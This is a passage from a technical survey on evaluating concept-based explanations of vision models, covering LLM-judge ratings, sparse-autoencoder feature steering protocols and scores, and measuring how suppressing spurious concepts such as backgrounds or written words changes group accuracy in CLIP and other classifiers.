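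Asking a judge to choose between two explanations was less reliable than scoring each one separately. Swapping the order of the explanations changed the preferred model in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the judge. Separate scores avoid this problem, but small differences between them may mean little. For example, two concept bottleneck models scored 0.553 and 0.550 on ImageNet-100, each based on 100 images.

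The ratings measure something other than accuracy, since the CBM with the highest accuracy on ImageNet-100 (84.1%) had the lowest of the five ratings (0.37). In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) also found reasonable agreement between a model judge and people, with rank correlations above 0.60 on six of nine quality scores. However, the explanations being judged came from multimodal language models, not CBMs.

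These ratings measure plausibility. Even the "Concept Faithfulness" criterion in the CBX-Bench instructions is about whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance". The judges never see the classifier's activations or the effect of changing a concept, so they cannot tell whether a score measures the concept it is named after. A program that ignored the classifier and listed five textbook features of the predicted species would probably get high marks. Karadag and colleagues caution that a top ranking doesn't prove an explanation is fully faithful.

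## Measuring what steering a feature does to the output

Steering tests whether changing a unit's activation changes the output as the unit's name implies. The evaluator sets the activation, or adds to it, while the network processes an image.

A feature's match score poorly predicts how well steering it will work. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 65,536 SAE features a match score and a steering score, which measures how well the steered output fits the feature's name. Of these features, 38.7% had an above-average match score and 43.9% had an above-average steering score. 18.8% were above average on both, close to the 17.0% expected if the two scores were unrelated.

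### The protocol

Let $x$ be a layer's activation vector for one image and $\hat x$ the SAE's reconstruction of it. Feature $k$ has activation $z_k$ and direction $d_k$, which has length 1. A steering experiment has seven steps:

1. Choose the feature, its name and all settings on one set of images, and use different images for the remaining steps.
2. Record the unsteered output twice, once with the original activations $x$ and once with the reconstruction $\hat x$.
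3. Set the feature's activation to a strength $s$, or add $s$ to it.
4. Repeat this for a range of strengths, starting with values that the feature reaches on ordinary images.
5. Read the output in a form about which the name makes a prediction, such as the probability of each species.
6. Repeat the experiment with random directions, moving the activations equally far.
7. Record the changes that the name does not account for, which are the off-target effects.

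#### Choosing features on separate data

Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the SAE features with the lowest combined match and steering scores, then trained new units for concepts that the SAE lacked. When they steered the model on a blank white image, the average steering score rose from 0.203 to 0.250. The retained features averaged 0.252 and the new units only 0.219, so the rise comes from discarding low-scoring features. However, the steering score was used both to select features and to measure the improvement. Testing the retained features on new images or questions would show how much of their advantage is real.

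#### Separating reconstruction error from the effect

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the error alone can change the output. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, measured this using CLIP as a classifier, which picks the class whose name has the text embedding most similar to the image's embedding. The table shows its accuracy with four versions of the final activations:

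| Activations | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.07% | 51.76% | 56.64% |
| SAE reconstruction | 58.22% | 48.08% | 36.33% |
| Reconstruction with active features amplified | 62.69% | 49.41% | 39.49% |
| Original plus the change caused by amplification | 64.52% | 52.69% | 58.14% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, amplifying the features in the reconstruction raised the score by 3 points over reconstruction alone. The score was still 17 points lower than with the original activations, because reconstruction alone lowered it by 20.

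The last row avoids the problem by leaving the reconstruction error in place. For a single feature, the equivalent is

$$x' = x + (s - z_k)\,d_k.$$

Some evaluators instead pass the decoded vector $\hat x + (s - z_k)d_k$ to the rest of the model, which differs from $x'$ by the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* does this in its steering experiments. The right baseline for such experiments is a run with the SAE attached and every feature unchanged.

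The intervention code also needs checking. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, multiplied a CLIP neuron's activations by 0 and by 2 and measured how far the image embedding moved. He first multiplied them by 1, which should change nothing, and required the embedding to match that of an ordinary run to within one millionth.

#### Setting, adding or multiplying

Suppose a feature has an activation of 0 on one photograph and 4 on another. Three common interventions change it by different amounts:

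| Intervention | Change on the first photograph | Change on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 6 | +6 | +2 |
| Add 6 | +6 | +6 |
| Multiply by 2 | 0 | +4 |

Setting a feature's activation gives it the same final value on every image, while adding to the activation changes it by the same amount on every image. Multiplying affects only images on which the feature is already active, so it stays closer to normal conditions but can't show the effect of introducing the concept where the feature is inactive.

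In a vision transformer, the evaluator must also decide which patches to change. Most of the studies here set the feature on all of them. A photograph would never activate a "yellow belly" feature on every patch, including the sky. Repeating the test on only the patches that contain the bird would show whether this affects the result.

#### Random directions and off-target effects

In this invented example, an evaluator strengthens a "yellow belly" feature and then moves the activations equally far in a random direction:

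| Species | Yellow belly | Unsteered probability | Feature strengthened | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Kingbird | Yes | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tropical Kingbird | Yes | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gray Kingbird | No | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mallard | No | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Steering with the feature raises the combined output for the two yellow-bellied species from 0.30 to 0.70, while the random direction raises it only to 0.31, which supports the feature's name. The Mallard's rise of 0.05 is an off-target effect, but the random direction produces the same rise, so any disturbance of the activations may cause it.

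One random direction is not enough. If $m$ out of $R$ random directions have at least as large an effect as the feature, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+m}{1+R}.$$

If none of 99 random directions has an effect as large as the feature's, $p$ is 0.01. When steering changes the feature's activation on an image by $s - z_k$, each unit-length random direction must be multiplied by $|s - z_k|$ so that both changes are the same size. Other SAE features, chosen at random, are a stricter control because the network's activations normally vary along their directions, and changes in those directions are more likely to affect the output.

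### The steerability score

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, proposed a score that doesn't require a name for the feature. They compute the dot product of the image's CLIP embedding with the embedding of each word in a 5,000-word vocabulary. A softmax turns these products into a probability for each word. They then set one SAE feature to strength $s$ on all patches and recompute the probabilities.

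If $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde P_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ before and after steering, and $I$ is the set of images, the steerability of feature $f$ is

$$S_f = \sum_{v} \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\big(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2.$$

As printed in the paper, this formula lacks the sum over $v$ and would give a separate number for each word. The paper's explanation of the score adds up the squares over words, so the sum belongs in any implementation.

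Squaring gives higher scores to features that concentrate their effect on a few words. Suppose all the words have probabilities close to zero before steering. If steering moves all the probability to "dragon", the score is $1^2 = 1$. If it divides the probability equally among four words, the score is $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$. In general, $n$ equally likely words give a score of $1/n$.

Joseph and colleagues count a feature as steerable if its score is above 0.10. A feature can pass by dividing the probability equally among nine words, or by raising a single word's probability by 0.32 and spreading the rest thinly.

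One experiment tested 12,000 of the 49,152 features in an SAE trained on layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/32, using a steering strength of 150. Of these, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, including about 100 that moved practically all the probability to one word. The steerable share was typically 10–15% in CLIP's deeper layers.

Anyone who reimplements the score with embeddings of length 1 has to multiply the dot products by CLIP's scale factor, about 100, before applying the softmax. Otherwise no word out of 5,000 could have a probability above 0.0015, and every feature would fail.

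### What the steerability score leaves out

The steerability score measures how strongly and narrowly a feature affects the output. The formula doesn't use the feature's name, so a feature named "pencil" gets a perfect score if steering it moves all the probability to "dragon". To test the name as well, an evaluator can report how much steering raises the probability of "pencil" and how that increase ranks against the increases for other words.

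The score also ignores whether the promoted words are related. A feature that divides the probability between "carrot" and "organization" scores 0.5, the same as one that divides it between "boat" and "ship". Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a second measure,

$$D_f = \sum_v P(v \mid f)\,\lVert v - \mu\rVert,$$

where $P(v \mid f)$ is the probability of word $v$ after steering, $v$ also stands for the word's embedding, and $\mu$ is the average embedding of the vocabulary. They report that it correlates positively with how steerable and single-minded features look on inspection.

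However, their justification for it doesn't work. It assumes that the words are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, so that $\mu$ is close to zero. Every word is then about 1 away from $\mu$, so $D_f$ is about 1 whichever words the feature promotes.

A more direct measure is the average cosine similarity between two words drawn from the steered probabilities:

$$R_f = \sum_u\sum_v P(u \mid f)\,P(v \mid f)\cos(u, v).$$

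For two equally likely words, $R_f$ is 0.50 if their embeddings are perpendicular and 0.95 if their cosine is 0.9. CLIP's word embeddings are all somewhat similar, so it is best to subtract the average embedding before computing $R_f$.

#### The choice of words

Steerability also depends on the vocabulary. If "dragon" has all the probability and the evaluator adds three synonyms that CLIP scores equally highly, the steerability score falls from 1 to 0.25 although the feature has not changed. A missing word can also lower the score. One feature mainly promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", and no single word came to dominate as the feature's strength increased. Joseph and colleagues believe its true concept wasn't in the vocabulary. Scores from different vocabularies are therefore not comparable.

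#### Words that lose probability

Because the changes in probability are squared, a loss raises the score as much as an equal gain. Suppose each photograph has one word with a probability of 0.8 before steering, and steering a feature spreads the probability evenly over all 5,000 words. The feature promotes no particular word, but its score is about $0.8^2 = 0.64$, far above the threshold. A feature that moves all the probability to "dragon" would score about $1 + 0.64 = 1.64$ on the same photographs. The score works as intended only if the unsteered probabilities are spread thinly. Counting only the words that gain probability solves the problem.

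#### Strengths far outside the normal range

Joseph and colleagues chose a strength of 150 because higher values produced no further change. If a feature never exceeds 3 on ordinary images, 150 is fifty times its natural maximum. They suggest such extreme values may explain why some features spread probability over hundreds or thousands of words.

Layer 11 is the last layer of this network, so little more than a normalisation step and a linear projection follows it. Normalisation fixes the overall size of the activations, which means that a very strong feature crowds out everything else. As a simplified example, suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the feature's direction is (1, 0). This is what remains after scaling the vector to length 1:

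| Amount added | Activations | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| 5 | (8, 4) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 150 | (153, 4) | (1.00, 0.03) |

At a strength of 150, almost nothing of the original photograph is left, which would explain why higher values made no difference. So the score mainly shows which words lie closest to the feature's direction, and shows little about how the feature changes the classification of a particular image.

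Random directions could score well under these conditions too. With a scale factor of 100, a word whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable, so even a meaningless direction might concentrate the probability on a few words. Joseph and colleagues compared features with neurons but not with random directions, so it is unclear how many of the 1,322 features owe their scores to what the SAE learned.

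An evaluator should express each steering strength as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on ordinary images, and report the score both at this maximum and at the plateau.

### Comparing features with neurons

Joseph and colleagues also counted how many words steering could reach. Steering with a quarter of the layer's SAE features reached about 11% of the vocabulary (550 words), while steering with a quarter of its neurons reached about 1% (50 words). They conclude that features give much better control than neurons.

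The samples contained 12,288 of the 49,152 features and 192 of the layer's 768 neurons, a quarter of each. The average neuron added 0.26 words, almost six times as many as the average feature, which added 0.045. This ratio is unfair to the features, because a larger sample contains more units that promote the same word. The share of steerable units was similar for both.

The SAE still has a practical advantage. If the remaining neurons reached new words at the same rate, all 768 would reach about 200, well below the 550 that a quarter of the features reached. But this advantage may come only from having more directions to try, which steering along 12,288 random directions would test. An evaluator could also set neurons to large negative values, which would double the number of directions they offer.

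(The paper's formula for coverage counts features above a threshold, while the reported percentages count words. The two differ whenever several features promote the same word.)

Kulkarni and colleagues scored features and neurons individually by the similarity between the steered model's answer and the unit's name. Features averaged 0.232 and neurons 0.173, and about 73% of the features scored above the neurons' average. This is better evidence that individual features are easier to steer than neurons. The names may explain part of the gap, though, because a polysemantic neuron with a strong effect may score low if no single name describes it accurately.

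### Other ways to read the output

Steering studies measure very different outputs, and many steer generators instead of classifiers. The two main generators are LLaVA, in which a language model answers questions about an image that CLIP encoded, and UnCLIP, which generates a new image from a CLIP embedding.

| Study | Steered model | Output | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP as a classifier | Probabilities of 5,000 words | A large change concentrated on a few words |
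| Chatzoudis and colleagues | CLIP as a classifier | Predicted class | Higher accuracy |
| Bocini | CLIP's image encoder | Image embedding | Any movement |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | LLaVA, a generator | One-word answer | Similarity to the feature's name |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | UnCLIP, a generator | New image | Similarity to the 16 images that most activate the feature |
| Pach and colleagues | LLaVA, a generator | Free text | The concept appears or disappears and the rest stays intact |

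Both classifiers in this table use CLIP to match images to text. None of these experiments steered a conventional classifier trained on a fixed set of labels.

#### Classification accuracy

Visual Sparse Steering (Chatzoudis et al.) raised the accuracy of two versions of CLIP by 0.9 to 4.1 points across three datasets. It multiplies all of an image's active features by $\gamma$ and adds the resulting change, weighted by $\lambda$, to the original activations. Because it changes all these features together, it can't test whether any one feature does what its name implies.

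It is also unclear how much the features contribute to the gain. Chatzoudis and colleagues show that, before a final rescaling, their method computes

$$x' = x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat x - x), \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1),$$

where $b$ is the SAE's offset, which is close to the average activation vector. If the SAE reconstructed perfectly, the last term would be zero and the individual features would no longer matter. The method would simply exaggerate how an image differs from the average image. Using $x + \alpha(x - b)$ without an SAE is therefore an essential control.

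The formula also simplifies the strength sweep, which needs to vary only $\alpha$ because the steered activations depend on $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ only through $\alpha$. Chatzoudis and colleagues varied $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ separately and found good results over a wide range, typically where $\lambda\gamma$ was between 2 and 3. But settings with the same $\lambda\gamma$ can have different values of $\alpha$. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.2$, $\alpha$ is 0.4, while with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 2.4$ it is 1.4, even though $\lambda\gamma$ is 2.4 in both cases.

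Steering can lower accuracy when the SAE reconstructs activations poorly. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used one SAE for several datasets, steering lowered accuracy on CUB from 51.8% to 48.8%. The SAE's squared reconstruction error on CUB was almost twice the variance of the activations. Skipping images with a large error brought accuracy back to 51.8%, mostly because the method then steered almost no images. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, skipping images did not prevent the loss of accuracy at the strictest setting. Accuracy was 31.6% without steering, 30.8% with steering on all images, and 30.4% with steering on only the 54% of images that passed the error check.

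#### Similarity to the feature's name

Kulkarni and colleagues show LLaVA a white image, set one feature to 50 on all patches, and ask for a one-word description. The score is the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the answer and the feature's name. Unlike the steerability score, it tests whether the name matches the feature's effect on the output. It also gives partial credit for related answers, such as "foot" for a "heel" feature.

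CLIP-Dissect assigns the name, so a low score can mean that the feature has little effect, that the name is wrong, or that the language model's answer misdescribes the steered activations. Unrelated words usually have some similarity too, so comparing each answer with the names of randomly chosen other features would show what score to expect by chance.

For UnCLIP, Kulkarni and colleagues compare the steered image with the 16 images that most activate the feature, because steering sometimes produces noisy images that image–text models can't score properly. This tests whether the feature's effect resembles what activates it, but it doesn't use the feature's name.

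Steering scores for LLaVA and UnCLIP had a correlation of only 0.06 across 1,329 named concepts that Kulkarni and colleagues had built into both systems. The systems use different scores and different versions and layers of CLIP, so the experiment can't identify the cause of the low correlation. It still shows that a good steering result in one system is little reason to expect a good result in another, and the same applies to a classifier.

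Pach and colleagues ran a similar check with features set to 100. They measured the CLIP similarity between LLaVA's one-word answer and the images that most activate the feature. As upper and lower reference points, they measured the similarity of ImageNet photographs to their correct class names (0.283) and to random ones (0.185). On a white image, steering raised the similarity from 0.212 to 0.259, which is 48% of the distance between the two reference points. They understate this as a 22% gain within the range, because they calculated the gain relative to the unsteered value.

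#### Inserting and suppressing concepts

Pach and colleagues also tested 100 features in LLaVA with longer outputs. To insert a concept, they strengthened its feature while LLaVA answered requests such as "Invent a new holiday". To suppress one, they set its feature to a negative value while LLaVA described images. They used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge the results. For comparison, they also steered with a difference in means, the simplest form of the pattern-based CAV described earlier.

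| Outcome | SAE feature | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: the concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Insertion: the answer follows the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Insertion: both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppression: the concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Suppression: an unrelated concept remains | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Suppression: both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

SAE features have no advantage when judged only by whether the concept appears or disappears. The difference shows up in the off-target measures, so each experiment needs at least one.

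The suppression result is more convincing than the insertion result. Both methods remove the concept equally often, but the SAE features damage unrelated content far less. For insertion, the difference in means succeeds more often and also disrupts the answer more often, as one would expect if it simply steered the model more strongly. Testing both methods at a range of strengths would allow a comparison at the same success rate.

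Steering strength affects this trade-off. For example, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA for a short love poem while strengthening a "pencil" feature. The poem stayed on topic at first, then began to mention properties of pencils, and eventually was only about pencils. The concept was clearest at the highest strength, but by then LLaVA was no longer following the request.

Pach and colleagues acknowledge that features with high MonoSemanticity scores don't always steer precisely. Steering a "golden retriever" feature, for instance, can make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. They suggest that LLaVA's language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does. A classifier trained to recognise breeds might respond more precisely, but this would have to be tested on that classifier. Some features that detect a concept well have no clear steering effect.

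### Predicting the effect before measuring it

Steering thousands of features at many strengths is slow. The directional derivative that TCAV uses offers a shortcut. If $F(x)$ is the output, such as a species' logit, the predicted effect of setting feature $k$ to $s$ is

$$F(x') - F(x) \approx (s - z_k)\,\nabla F(x)\cdot d_k.$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which then serves for every feature in the layer.

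In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared predicted effects with measured ones. Their study covers four language models and no vision models, so it is useful here only as an example of the method. They chose features on 7,063 prompts, measured effects on 1,755 others, and left the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place.

Gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in output in 91–97% of the cases where setting a single feature to zero had any effect. A linear model fitted to activations and outputs was right in only 17–35%. In many of its failures, the linear model predicted no change because it used only the last position in the text, and some features were active only at earlier positions.

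Gradients also predicted the direction of the steering effect for nearly all features when steering strength was scaled to each feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the measured effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

Image classifiers may not have the same limits, but an evaluator can find theirs by plotting predicted and measured effects against steering strength. Suppose the gradient predicts that a species' probability rises by 0.02 for each unit of activation. At a strength of 3, the predicted rise is 0.06, which is plausible. At a strength of 150, it is 3, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

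## Measuring what removing a concept does to errors and to other abilities

If a classifier makes mistakes because it relies on an irrelevant concept, suppressing that concept should correct the mistakes without changing the classifier's other abilities. To test this, an evaluator chooses a task on which a known irrelevant concept misleads the classifier, suppresses the concept, and measures both the errors it caused and the abilities that should have stayed the same.

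The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds from CUB pasted onto photographs of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but in training the background nearly always matches the bird. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 3,498 training images of landbirds on land, 184 of landbirds on water, 56 of waterbirds on land and 1,057 of waterbirds on water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, hair colour can mislead a classifier of gender, and gender can mislead a classifier of hair colour. In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on the picture, such as "tiger", and CLIP may answer "tiger".

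Removing a concept can correct an error only if the classifier makes that error in the first place. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped Waterbirds as a test because DINOv2, SigLIP and another vision transformer did not seem to learn the link between background and bird.

### Measuring accuracy by group

Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. If $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $n_g$ is its number of test images, then

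$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{\sum_g n_g A_g}{\sum_g n_g}, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g.$$

*SAGE* (2026) reports both measures for Waterbirds and CelebA. This invented test set shows why the average is not enough:

| Group | Images | Correct before suppression | Correct after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 665 (95%) | 651 (93%) |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 35 (70%) | 40 (80%) |
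| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 (40%) | 35 (70%) |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 180 (90%) | 172 (86%) |
| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 40% | 70% |

Average accuracy falls slightly, although worst-group accuracy rises by 30 points. Accuracy rises from 55% to 75% on the 100 images with a misleading background and falls from 93.9% to 91.4% on the other 900.

An evaluator should report accuracy for all four groups, because worst-group accuracy can also rise if the classifier answers "waterbird" more often. That would raise accuracy on both waterbird groups and lower it on both landbird groups. In the table, the two groups with misleading backgrounds improve and the other two get slightly worse, as expected if the classifier relies less on the background.

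These figures all come from the task itself. To measure damage to other abilities, the evaluator also records the drop in accuracy on unrelated tasks, such as recognising aircraft.

### Results for CLIP

Joseph and colleagues ran the test on CLIP ViT-B/32 without training it on the tasks. They split the training images by whether the cue was present and selected every SAE feature in a layer whose average activation was higher with the cue by more than a threshold $\tau$:

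$$\bar z_j(\text{cue}) - \bar z_j(\text{no cue}) > \tau.$$

They set the selected features to zero, chose $\tau$ on validation images, and measured accuracy on separate test images. A strict rule chose the threshold with the best overall and worst-group accuracy. A relaxed rule let the other groups lose up to 4% if the worst group gained. On CelebA, the task was to recognise gender, with blond hair as the cue. These are the best worst-group accuracies for each type of suppression:

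| Suppressed units | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 22.43% |
| SAE features, strict rule | 81.11% (layers 7 and 8) | 24.61% (layer 2) |
| SAE features, relaxed rule | 86.67% (layer 9) | 36.60% (layer 5) |
| CLIP's own neurons, either rule | 80.56% | 22.43% |
| Random SAE features, either rule | 78.89% | 22.59% |

Overall accuracy rose as well, under the relaxed rule from 92.78% to 94.72% on CelebA and from 68.81% to 70.07% on Waterbirds. (For the strict rule on Waterbirds, the paper's main table pairs 24.61% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but the appendix shows that these come from two different SAEs. The SAE with the better worst group had an overall accuracy of 68.99%.)

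The steps between reported scores imply that the worst group has 180 test images in CelebA and 642 in Waterbirds. The strict gains are therefore only 6 images in CelebA and 14 in Waterbirds, and the relaxed gains are 16 and 91. Even the relaxed result on Waterbirds is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The table also shows only the best of the 58 combinations of layer and SAE that Joseph and colleagues tested on CelebA, and the highest of 58 test scores will be partly luck. Choosing the layer and SAE on validation images too, then reporting only that combination's test score, would avoid this. The full set of strict results is more convincing than the maximum, since worst-group accuracy rose in 40 combinations and stayed the same in the other 18.

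Suppressing random features changed almost nothing, so the gains don't come from suppressing just any features. But an SAE feature is inactive on most images, where setting it to zero has no effect. Suppressing random features with the same average activation as the selected ones would be a stricter control.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that spread-out concepts such as backgrounds are easiest to isolate in early layers, and local ones such as blond hair in later layers. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two tasks and because the best layer for Waterbirds changes from 2 to 5 under a different selection rule.

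Classifiers trained on Waterbirds do far better. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 91.6% for Group DRO and 92.3% for Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). Group DRO trains a network to reduce its loss on the worst group, while DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced groups. The gap shows how much room for improvement remains, but it doesn't measure the quality of the SAE features, because both methods start from a ResNet-50 and learn from labelled birds.

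Methods that add training images need a control for the extra data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) includes a control with the same amount of data, and its method did better than that control. The method's worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when background and bird always matched in training.

### Misleading words and the ability to read

For typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues compared ImageNet-100 photographs with copies that had words added. They selected features in CLIP's last layer with $\tau = 1$, then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one. This gave 495 of 49,152 features. They compared suppression with Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to the text prompt:

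| Defence | RTA-100 (1,000 images) | PAINT (110 images) | Disentangling (180 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE suppression | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppression clearly helps, and it lowers ordinary ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points. Joseph and colleagues describe the result as state of the art, but their method, used alone, leads only on PAINT, where one point is about one image.

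Ordinary photographs are also a poor place to look for damage, because recognising them rarely requires reading. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, tested reading directly. They suppressed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between patches, if those heads looked mainly at written words. In CLIP ViT-L, they switched off the output of 29 of 288 heads to the summary token:

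| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 attacks | 54.4% | 71.0% |
| PAINT attacks | 61.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| Food-101 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft types | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| Reading a word, small list of candidates | 65.8% | 35.5% |

The model lost almost no accuracy on the three ordinary tasks, but it lost about 30 points on reading. Across five model sizes and two list lengths, the reading loss ranged from about 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues say their models are unsuitable for tasks that involve text. The small loss on ImageNet-100 is partly by design, since the selection procedure stops before accuracy on that dataset falls by a full point, so Food-101 and aircraft are fairer tests of ordinary performance.

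They also tried a much simpler defence, which detects text in the image and blurs it. On ImageNet-100 with added words, blurring raised ViT-L's accuracy from 51.9% to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for suppressing heads, but suppression adds no work for each new image. A suppression study should include a baseline like this, because outperforming an undefended model doesn't show that editing the network is the best solution.

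### Correcting for artifacts

The design of these tests comes from earlier work on artifacts, such as skin markers in photographs of lesions. Joseph and colleagues cite Pahde and colleagues, who proposed the pattern-based CAVs described earlier, and *From Hope to Safety* (2023). Both works build on Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced in two versions. The augmentative version adds the artifact's direction to activations during further training, so the network learns to ignore it. The projective version, P-ClArC, suppresses the direction without retraining.

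Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, write P-ClArC as

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - \bar a^{-}),$$

where $v$ is the artifact's direction with length 1 and $\bar a^{-}$ is the average activation vector of images without the artifact. Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\bar a^{-} = (1, 2)$ and an image has $a = (5, 5)$. The image exceeds the average by 4.8 along $v$, so its corrected activations are $(5, 5) - 4.8\,v = (2.12, 1.16)$. Along $v$, the image now has the same value as an average clean image, 2.2. Projecting to zero instead could produce a value that no clean image has.

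The formula assumes that clean images don't vary along $v$. Bareeva and colleagues found that they do. In a skin-lesion classifier, for example, pale skin and white patches activated the direction for light reflections. They therefore tested a conditional version that corrects an image only when a detector finds the artifact. The table shows two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on two classes of FunnyBirds with a green box as the artifact, and one trained on skin lesions with three artifacts:

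| Dataset | Correction | Accuracy without artifact | Accuracy with artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds | None | 98.8% | 12.1% |
| FunnyBirds | Every image | 40.1% | 100.0% |
| FunnyBirds | Only if the detector finds the artifact | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Skin lesions | None | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| Skin lesions | Every image | 61.0% | 80.4% |
| Skin lesions | Only if the detector finds an artifact | 83.0% | 82.1% |

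The corrected network apparently assigns every image to the first class. Its F1 on clean images, averaged over the two classes, is 28.6%, exactly what a network would get by doing so. A test using only birds with the green box would miss this failure and show a perfect correction, because all of those birds belong to the first class.

On skin lesions, correcting every image lowered clean accuracy by 22 points and did not improve accuracy on images with artifacts. Judging from the scores, there were only 56 images with artifacts, so the conditional version's gain of 1.7 points amounts to one image.

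Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ClArC methods with Group DRO, DFR and a method that adds edited training images. The last was the most consistent. They also found that choosing settings is unreliable when the validation set has few images from the minority groups. For instance, with four validation images of waterbirds on land, a single correct guess raises that group's accuracy by 25 points. Choosing settings on the larger test set would be more stable but would bias the final score.

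### Removing a useful concept along with the cue

A cue that misleads a classifier usually does so because it occurs together with something useful, which makes the two hard to separate. Suppose a layer has one activation for water ($w$) and one for the shape of a waterbird ($s$), each 0 or 1. Half the images have water, and 95% of those show waterbirds, compared with 5% of the others. The difference between the average activations with and without water is $(1, 0.9)$, which is almost as much bird as water. After removing this direction, all that remains of an image is the value $0.67w - 0.74s$:

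| Image | Remaining value |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | −0.07 |
| Landbird on water | 0.67 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.74 |

The two common groups are now almost impossible to tell apart, and the background still affects the value. Computing one difference for waterbirds and another for landbirds, then averaging the two differences, gives the correct direction, $(1, 0)$.

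*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) examines a method that trains a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the activations, and then removes the direction the probe uses. In an extreme case, the probe relies entirely on features for the main task, so the first removal step damages those features and leaves the unwanted concept untouched. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a method that explicitly tries to protect the useful concept. One example removes smiling from CelebA images while preserving information about glasses, in a sample where the two attributes are both present or both absent in 90% of images.

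Selecting SAE features by their average activation carries the same risk. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of images with land backgrounds. A feature that detected waterbirds perfectly and ignored the background could therefore pass Joseph and colleagues' selection rule. Their validation step offers some protection, but comparing activations within each kind of bird would address the problem directly.

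Bărbălău, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much usefulness different removals cost. They removed gender from CLIP's embeddings of CelebA photographs and tested hair colour, the reverse of Joseph and colleagues' task. Their gender-bias score measures how far the gender mix of retrieved images departs from that of the dataset:

| Removal | Gender bias (lower is better) | Worst-group AUC for hair colour |
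|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Set SAE features to zero and decode | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out a direction built from the SAE's encoder | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| The same, with weights adjusted to protect hair colour | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Setting features to zero reduced the AUC almost to chance. Some of this loss may come from the SAE's reconstruction error, and running the SAE with every feature unchanged would show how much. The protected version kept nearly all of the useful information but removed less of the bias, so evaluating a removal method requires measuring both.

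### Removing one of several cues

A classifier may also switch to another cue when one is removed. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested this on UrbanCars, where both the background and an extra object are misleading. They removed cues from CLIP's embeddings, then trained a linear classifier on the edited embeddings. One removal method, PRISM, learns its projection from text descriptions of the cues, and another, PRISM-mini, uses a simpler orthogonal projection.

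| Removal | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 38.7% |
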